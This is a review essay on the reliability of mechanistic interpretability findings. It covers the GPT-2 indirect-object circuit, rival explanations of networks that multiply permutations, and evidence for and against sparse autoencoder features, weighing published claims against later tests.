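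Shi and colleagues also compared the IOI circuit with 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This rules out luck, but the test is easy to pass, because even a random circuit of that size will usually miss some connection that the task needs. Removing the IOI circuit also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. However, with one kind of replacement for the removed parts, removing the circuit had a larger effect than removing the entire model, so they advise against relying on removal tests alone.

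Their tests have weaknesses too. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data fail to show a difference, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. They also report that a circuit for completing Python documentation passes the minimality test in the main text but fails it in the appendix. Their results for the IOI circuit are consistent throughout.

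### Several perfect circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines rival circuits for the same behaviour in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Its circuits need zero error, where the error is the share of inputs on which circuit and network disagree:

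$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) = g(x_i)]$$

Many different circuits matched the network's outputs with zero error, and many of these could support several interpretations. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, didn't settle the matter, because two candidate algorithms both fitted perfectly, each in several places.

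Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they aim to explain the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They leave open whether such incompatibility matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works, but understanding how the network reaches its answer requires stricter criteria.

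XOR has only four possible inputs, so matching it is far easier than matching GPT-2 on thousands of sentences, and nobody can list all of GPT-2's circuits. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would also reject the rivals that omit a parallel route. But the naive IOI circuit shows that a milder version of the problem exists in a real language model. The naive circuit is part of the full circuit, so the two don't contradict each other, yet the naive one scores higher on faithfulness even though it leaves out heads the model can use.

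### A stress test for the roles of heads

To call a head a "name mover" is to claim that it has a particular role, as well as that it matters. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested what it takes to justify such a claim. The experiments, from June 2026, ran three chatbots from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

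Quirke distinguished four kinds of evidence about what an attention head does: removing the head damages the behaviour; a probe can decode the requested operation from the head's activation; restoring that activation in the same prompt repairs the damage; and moving it to another prompt makes the model perform the operation there. Researchers often treat the first three as enough to assign the head a role.

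In Qwen, one head in the first layer seemed to help with adding times. Removing a set of five heads that included it lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the head's own activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing the head. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the patch had carried over something broader than "add".

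In Quirke's main table, all eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests failed the fourth. The full procedure covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type. To check that the method could detect a transferable operation, Quirke inserted a known task vector into a Qwen prompt that left the task open, and success rose from 26.7% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. A similar intervention did override the prompt in a toy transformer, but in only one of three training runs, and it acted on the residual stream instead of on a head. Quirke therefore accepts that the negative results don't prove that transferable operations are absent, although "Not Transferable" in the title is a stronger claim.

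The study didn't retest GPT-2's IOI heads, and the original evidence for some of them comes closer to passing the fourth test. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences where the names stood in different positions. This lowered the gap at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect. The comparison supports the claim that these heads pass on a position, although it measured a drop in the gap and not a switch to a new answer. There is also direct evidence for the role of the name movers, since the weights of all three copy a name correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues admit that they skipped further checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

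### A narrower account of the circuit

The roles of the name movers and the position signal have held up best. Makelov and colleagues' successful residual-stream patch, which acted on the order of the names, is consistent with the role of the position signal. None of the later tests suggests that the main heads are irrelevant to the task. The claim that the circuit "completes the bulk of this task" needs more qualification, because it holds for the average logit gap between two names, on sentences from 15 templates, with the MLPs intact and one method of knocking out heads. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers usually discover a circuit with one narrow prompt format, so the model may use other components when the wording changes.

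The account also applies to only one model. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name. *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, an informal forum discussion, suggests that a different model of the same size does the task by combining MLPs. The full title of the 2022 paper refers only to "a Circuit" for the task in GPT-2 small, which remains accurate.

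Later researchers have sometimes treated the published circuit as definitive by using it to grade automatic methods. Miller and colleagues' example of the mismatched answer key shows one risk of doing so. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) raises another risk, that AI agents may already know the published answer. It reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of attention head but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

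## Three explanations of one small network that multiplies group elements

Researchers can't run GPT-2 on every possible sentence, so an explanation of its behaviour might always fail on one they didn't try. In 2023 and 2024, three groups explained a much smaller network, which has only 14,400 possible inputs. They used the same task and basic design but reached different conclusions about what the network computes.

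### Combining permutations

The network learns to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. Reversing the row 1 2 3 gives 3 2 1, and then swapping the first two places gives 2 3 1. Given "swap the first two" and "reverse", the network should output the single permutation that turns 1 2 3 into 2 3 1. The six permutations of three objects form a group called S3. In a group, combining any two members gives a member of the group, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The researchers mainly used S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, which form 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs.

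The network has one hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons. Each neuron i adds a number l for the left permutation x to a number r for the right permutation y, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving out a constant, the score for each possible answer z is

$$f(z \mid x,y) = \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

Explaining the network means explaining the functions l, r and u. The task suits reverse engineering because researchers know every correct answer, can test every input and have a well-developed mathematical theory to draw on. These networks also "grok", meaning that they first memorise the training pairs and only much later start to answer the remaining pairs correctly, which suggests that they have found a general method.

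### The matrix explanation

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In S3, one 3×3 matrix reverses a list of three numbers and another swaps its first two entries. Multiplying the swap matrix by the reversal matrix gives a single matrix that reverses the list and then swaps:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

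All six matrices of this kind leave a list of three equal numbers unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 2×2 matrices, which form an irreducible representation, meaning one that can't be reduced further. The same procedure in S5 gives 4×4 matrices, known as the standard representation. The simpler sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

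Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when c is the right answer, because the matrix is then the identity. With the 2×2 matrices for S3, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong ones score 0 or −1.

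Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network closely. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. The numbers it had learned for the 120 permutations varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, which is how many a single sign and a 4×4 matrix require. Of the 128 neurons, 119 dealt with the standard representation, 7 with the sign, and 2 were always off. They could also recover the product matrix ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly. When they deleted the part of the activations corresponding to the standard product, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Deleting the parts that their algorithm did not need did not raise the loss.

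They then found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups and wrote that they could "completely characterize the family of circuits and features" that networks learn on this task. A workshop version had the bolder title *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*.

There was strong evidence that the network's weights and activations are closely related to these matrices, but weaker evidence about how the network multiplies them. The product of the two input matrices explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, while the separate matrices explained 39.6% and 37.1%.

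### The coset explanation

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and a coset is the set of elements produced by combining each member of a subgroup with one fixed element. In S3, the two permutations that leave object 3 in third place, 1 2 3 and 2 1 3, form a subgroup. Combining them with a fixed element on one side gives cosets that sort the six permutations by where object 3 ends up, while combining on the other side sorts them by which object ends up in third place.

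Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 and concluded that the neurons detect cosets. A version of their mechanism for S3 could test whether object 3 ends up first. The right permutation acts first and moves object 3 to some position k. The left permutation then moves whatever is in some position j to first place. Object 3 therefore ends up first exactly when j = k. A neuron could add 1, 0 or −1 for j = 1, 2 or 3 to −1, 0 or 1 for k = 1, 2 or 3, so that the sum is zero only when j = k. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that puts object 3 first. Enough tests of this kind leave only one possible answer.

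Stander and colleagues noticed the pattern when they plotted one neuron's inputs before the ReLU and saw that they took only a few distinct values. They measured how far a function f on the group concentrates on the cosets of a subgroup H by

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \mathrm{Var}[f|_{gH}]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

which is zero if f is constant on every coset. S5 has 156 subgroups, so they could try them all for each neuron. For over 99.2% of neurons, some subgroup gave a value below 1, and usually below 0.000001. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

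They also altered the networks to test definite predictions of their theory. Flipping the sign of only the left or only the right inputs should stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Flipping both should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect both positive and negative mismatches. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

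Stander and colleagues disputed the matrix explanation. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the network stored the matrices or multiplied them. They argued that its scores match the traces because it counts the cosets that contain both the right answer and a candidate. In S3, a candidate that agrees with the right answer in all three places has a trace of 2, one that agrees in a single place has a trace of 0, and one that agrees nowhere has a trace of −1. The trace is always one less than the number of matching places, so a network that counted matches would rank the candidates in the same order as one that multiplied matrices, and the scores that Chughtai and colleagues had used as evidence could not distinguish the two explanations.

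Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Yet they also wrote that they "completely reverse engineer" the networks. They said their coset explanation was consistent with all the earlier evidence, although they could not replicate some of it.

### A combined explanation

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. (This is not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) They found that the network uses the matrices through a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, which they call a ρ-set. For S3, one can picture the set as the three corners of an equilateral triangle. Each 2×2 matrix rotates or reflects the triangle, so every corner lands on a corner. For the standard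 representation of S5, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors b and b′ from the set 𝓑, and all the neurons in a circuit share one further vector a. The circuit's score for an answer z is

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\big]$$

The formula contains no separate step that multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y). The two inputs meet only inside the ReLU, where the network subtracts one number from another. Using the fact that the matrices only rearrange the set, Wu and colleagues rewrote the score as

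$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top (b - b')\big]$$

If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, and the penalty from each pair depends on how closely b and b′ align. They align perfectly when they are the same vector, but then b − b′ is zero and so is the ReLU, which removes the largest penalties. A wrong answer can align two different vectors and so receive a penalty.

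The formula accounts for both earlier observations. The left input to a neuron, bᵀρ(x)a, is a combination of entries of the matrix ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It also depends only on the member of the set that ρ(x) maps to b, so it is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have this ρ-set form. Their new contribution is to describe how a neuron's inputs relate to its output weights and how neurons relate to one another.

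It also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned the standard representation much more often than another representation of S5 that also uses 4×4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 vectors and needs 10² = 100 neurons, most of a 128-neuron layer.

### Explanations as proofs of accuracy

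Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs. They adapted a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Lawrence Chan and others. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without running it on every input.

A program called a verifier takes the network and a proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it works out a margin m, by which the idealised network is sure to prefer the right answer to any other. It also calculates a limit e on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If m is greater than e, the real network must be right too, so

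$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of pairs with } m(x,y) > e(x,y)}{|G|^2}$$

where |G| is the number of elements in the group. A false explanation can only weaken this guarantee, because the verifier checks it against the real weights. Testing every input takes time proportional to |G|³ for a given number of neurons, so Wu and colleagues required their verifiers to need only |G|². The ρ-set explanation makes this possible because the idealised network treats all input pairs alike, and checking one pair is enough to find the margin.

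Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Testing every input took 2.20 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but nothing for many of the others. The coset verifier guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues give no figure for the matrix explanation, which did not explain what the ReLU does. They say only that they could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

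The zero for the coset explanation doesn't show that it is false. All the networks did concentrate on cosets, but so would many other sets of weights, including some that give wrong answers. The verifier had to use the worst case for whatever the explanation left open. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that translating an informal explanation into a proof is itself informal.

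They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, their results were weak evidence for it.

The ρ-set explanation also failed on some networks, either because the vector a varied from neuron to neuron or because some pairs of vectors were missing. After excluding these networks, Wu and colleagues had 55% left, for which the average guarantee was 91.7%. They claim to understand only "roughly half" of the networks they examined, a far more modest claim than those of the two earlier groups. Even a tight guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one possible, as the rival circuits for XOR illustrate.

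### What reviewers could have seen

ICML published *A Toy Model of Universality* in 2023 and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* in 2024, before it began to release reviews, so there is no public record of whether a reviewer objected to either. The published version of the 2023 paper does contain signs of the problem. In the main text, Chughtai and colleagues say that they worked out the multiplication step explicitly only for the sign representation, where each "matrix" is a single number. Four neurons are enough to multiply two signs s and t:

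$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-s) = 2st$$

(Their appendix has plus signs throughout, which would give the same total for every input.) They expected larger matrices to work similarly, and gave a formula for multiplying entries equal to −1, 0 or 1. The formula needs a constant inside the ReLU. Their hidden layer had no bias term to supply one, although the learned inputs could have in principle.

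The appendix also contains a plot in which the network's learned numbers for the permutations form clusters that match cosets. Chughtai and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the clusters were meaningful, because the plotting method is partly random. A reviewer could hardly have deduced the ρ-set formula from these clues, but could reasonably have asked what justified the word "completely" when the central step was a conjecture for 119 of the 128 neurons.

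The first paper's three authors cooperated with the later researchers, as far as the record shows. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions throughout their project, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Chan helped to develop the proof method that Wu and colleagues later used. None of this shows whether the three accepted the coset explanation. Lan and colleagues open their case for continuous reviewing with this dispute, which they attribute to differences in experimental methodology. That seems doubtful, since Stander and colleagues deliberately recreated the original set-up, and the groups differed mainly in which properties of the neurons they looked for.

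### Later work on the same task

Later researchers found support for both halves of the combined explanation. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, studied the symmetries of regular polygons and found that neurons concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets. He, Wang and colleagues, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, found mathematically that a simplified form of training drives neurons towards single irreducible representations.

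A similar dispute arose over modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), a special case of the same task. Researchers had proposed two circuits, named Clock and Pizza. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* presents evidence that they are two forms of one mechanism, and describes itself as "fully resolving" the case.

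## Sparse autoencoders: do the features have single, real meanings?

In the permutation networks, researchers could examine all 128 neurons one at a time. Individual neurons reveal less about a language model, because many of them are polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break a small model's activations into features that are easier to label (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). The method soon became popular, and researchers have argued ever since about whether its features have single meanings and whether models use them.

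### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE takes the list of activations x from one place in a model and rebuilds it from a dictionary of directions, one for each feature. The first half, the encoder, works out how active each feature i is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction d by its activation, and adds the results to a constant c:

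$$\hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise a loss with two terms. In the version that Anthropic used in 2024, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, so training favours a dictionary that can represent each piece of text with only a few features. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

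The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. Researchers expect them to be because of the superposition hypothesis, but they have to check this after training. A person or a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short label, such as "Arabic script". To score the label, another person judges how well it fits, or a language model uses only the label to predict where the feature will activate in new text.

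### The evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They began with features for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. They chose these four because a simple program can recognise such text, and they called the features "cherry-picked".

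Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. The share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and only 25% where it was barely active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to a high value made the model produce text that fitted the label. The SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations, with no information about their effect on the output, so these results are good evidence that the model uses the feature.

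For a broader sample, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons at various levels of activity, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to use the label of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

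These results support what Bricken and colleagues called their most important claim, that the features are "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". They did not believe the features were completely monosemantic, since weak activations might have other meanings. They also took no position on whether a model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

Anthropic described the work less cautiously eight months later. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) wrote that the earlier paper had "demonstrated that sparse autoencoders could recover monosemantic features".

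### Thirty-four million features

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others respond to sarcasm, deception or errors in code. Many respond to the same concept in different languages. Some also respond to relevant images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

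The first item in the paper's list of key results is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The claim is true if it means that some features are interpretable, but it doesn't specify how many. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. The researchers chose their first four examples for their straightforward meanings and warned that these were not representative. They also cautioned against inferring much from the existence of a deception feature, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

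### Casper's criticism and an earlier illusion

On the day that paper appeared, Stephen Casper (2024), an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic in *EIS XIII* of overselling it. He had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, and judged that it had achieved only three of them. For instance, Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods can. He objected to the first key result, to the sentence about having recovered monosemantic features, and to the claim that the new features were "highly abstract". He considered these motte-and-bailey claims, which suggest something bold but can be defended as something modest. Peer review would normally reduce such problems, he wrote, but Anthropic did not take part in it.

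He also complained that the paper ignored earlier work on interpretability illusions, in particular *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. They had looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT. Within one collection of texts, these sentences often shared an obvious theme, but in another collection the same neuron's top sentences shared a different theme. The neuron had seemed to encode one simple concept but actually encoded something more complicated. The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons. Part of the cause was that any one collection contains only a narrow range of possible sentences, so they recommended testing a label on several collections.

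The criticism applies to Templeton and colleagues' examples, which come from the 20 passages in their dataset that activated each feature most strongly. They also provided random samples, and the 2023 team had scored features at every level of activity because polysemantic neurons can look monosemantic when only their strongest activations are examined. But sampling one dataset more widely doesn't test whether a feature's label holds on another. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to images is better evidence against an illusion, because images are very unlike the text used in training.

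It is less clear that peer review would have toned down the claims. A separate group, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), developed the method at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported interpretable features and used them to study the indirect-object task in finer detail than earlier methods allowed. Unlike Anthropic's papers, it went through open review at ICLR. In the published abstract, Huben and colleagues (the same group with the names in a different order) still concluded that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models". Finding interpretable directions does not establish that, because superposition is resolved only if those directions are the features the model stores.

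Several commenters on Casper's post defended Anthropic, pointing out that Chris Olah, who led the research, had told the *New York Times* that much remained to be done, and that the paper discussed the lack of a rigorous way to evaluate features. Casper had also blamed Anthropic's publicity for a letter to policymakers in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models. The commenters held the firm responsible for that false claim. Casper called their points "basically fair", but maintained that statements like the first key result contribute to the misconception.

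Another commenter examined a feature labelled as the concept of an AI becoming an existential threat. Some passages clearly about this subject barely activated it, including one about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own. The commenter picked this passage by hand, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. If it is common, someone using the feature to monitor a model would miss many relevant cases, even if every strong activation fitted the label.

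In the May 2026 preprint version, Templeton and colleagues kept all three sentences that Casper criticised. But they end its abstract by admitting that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features "faithfully capture model computations".

### Why a high reconstruction score can mislead

To find out how much of a model an SAE captures, researchers can replace the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. A common score is the fraction of the loss recovered:

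$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here L is the model's prediction loss, and L_zero is the loss with all the activations at that point set to zero. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main dictionary and 94.5% for one with 131,072 features.

Suppose a language model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE in place and to 13 with the activations set to zero. The score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. It is this high because setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has learned, leaving it far worse than even a very poor language model. A rise from 2 to 3 can still undo most of a model's training. The first reductions in loss take little computing power, since a model can achieve them by learning which words are common, but later reductions take more and more.

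An alternative measure is the computing power needed to train a model as good as the one with the SAE inserted. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the resulting model was about as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

The problem is less severe for Bricken and colleagues' figures, because they set only an MLP to zero rather than the whole residual stream. They also advised readers to take the figures with "a significant grain of salt", since explaining the last part of the loss might require a very large number of rare features. Arthur Conmy, who helped develop a later type of SAE, said his team kept the usual score mainly for continuity with Anthropic's work and would publish the raw losses so that readers could rescale them. He considered the comparison of computing power useful but resource-intensive, because it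 requires data on smaller models.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the features are real. A model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, yet researchers have found individual neurons hard to interpret.

### Features from untrained networks

Bricken and colleagues recognised that their features might reflect patterns in text rather than anything the model had learned. To test this, they shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which removed the learned structure, and trained another SAE on the result. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest, and concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure. They based this conclusion on inspecting the features, and invited readers to do the same.

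Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with automated scores in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to nearly 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each token, with different noise each time the same token appeared. A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE and tried to identify, from each label alone, which tokens activated the feature.

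Random models scored much closer to trained models than to the control. Many of the usual measures of SAE quality, such as variance explained, followed the same pattern. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "file" in an untrained network, and a language model can easily label it. Heap and colleagues also showed in a simplified case that multiplying superposed data by a random matrix leaves it superposed.

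The one clear difference they found was that features in later layers of trained models depended less on particular tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had noticed by eye. The automated scores did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is at least as easy to label as one for an abstract idea.

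Heap and colleagues later weakened their conclusions. In the January 2025 version, they wrote that SAEs could not always distinguish trained from random models, "suggesting they provide limited insights" into what a model has learned to compute. In a revised version, they confined the finding to "certain conditions" and to aggregate scores, and said it doesn't imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. Their experiments support the revised version better. The result undermines papers that use a high average labelling score as proof of learned features, but it doesn't explain how Bricken and colleagues were able to change the model's output predictably.

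### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline started with random decoder directions and allowed limited changes to them. Most of the tests used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model.

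The abstract reports that these baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", with 0.87 against 0.90 for labelling accuracy, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The full results are more mixed. In one comparison, an ordinary SAE explained 0.85 of the variance and the soft-frozen one 0.79, but the versions with a fully frozen decoder or encoder explained only 0.58 and 0.60. In the editing test, the version with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. Only about 30% of the features from the frozen encoder had a labelling accuracy above 0.7.

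The close matches mostly came from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. If u is the starting direction and t is any direction perpendicular to it, the SAE can still learn

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,t$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 to t. Two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a great deal about the model while staying within the limit.

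The probing result is harder to dismiss. Researchers choose the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, then test how well it classifies new examples. In one comparison, the SAE with a fully frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The editing test has a similar weakness, because it trains a mask to select which features to change. As with DAS, this training may find a combination that works even when the individual features mean little.

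They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other types still recovered almost none.

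This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, although the TopK result shows that an SAE can find them under favourable conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs usually can't fully recover the true features except in extreme cases. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than "a verdict against SAEs". Adebayo and colleagues had described their work on saliency maps in a similar way.

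Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks and recommended abandoning two of its tests. When rerun on the same SAE, the other tests gave noisier results than researchers had assumed, so score gaps as small as 0.03 may mean little. Sam Marks, a defender of SAEs, argues that probing doesn't test whether features represent concepts cleanly. He says even a perfect set of features might not produce probes that work much better on new data than probes trained on the raw activations.

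### Different seeds and different sizes

If SAEs discover the features a model really uses, training a second SAE on the same model should produce much the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had some evidence of this kind. They trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and found close counterparts of their four chosen features, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models.

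Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared whole dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting point. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. The overlap was greater for ReLU SAEs, the kind that Bricken and colleagues had used, than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Their result is compatible with the earlier one, since features for something as distinctive as Arabic script may turn up every time even if most others do not.

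The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a unique, complete set of features that can't be divided further. When they added features from a large SAE to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, which meant that the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained an SAE on another SAE's feature directions to see whether those features could be broken down. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

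The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations. Suppose a model represents those three ideas in perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Three separate features would add 3λ to the loss. A single Einstein feature pointing midway between them would reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √3 and add only about 1.73λ. If the dictionary has room for an Einstein feature, training will tend to create one, whether or not the model treats Einstein as a single concept.

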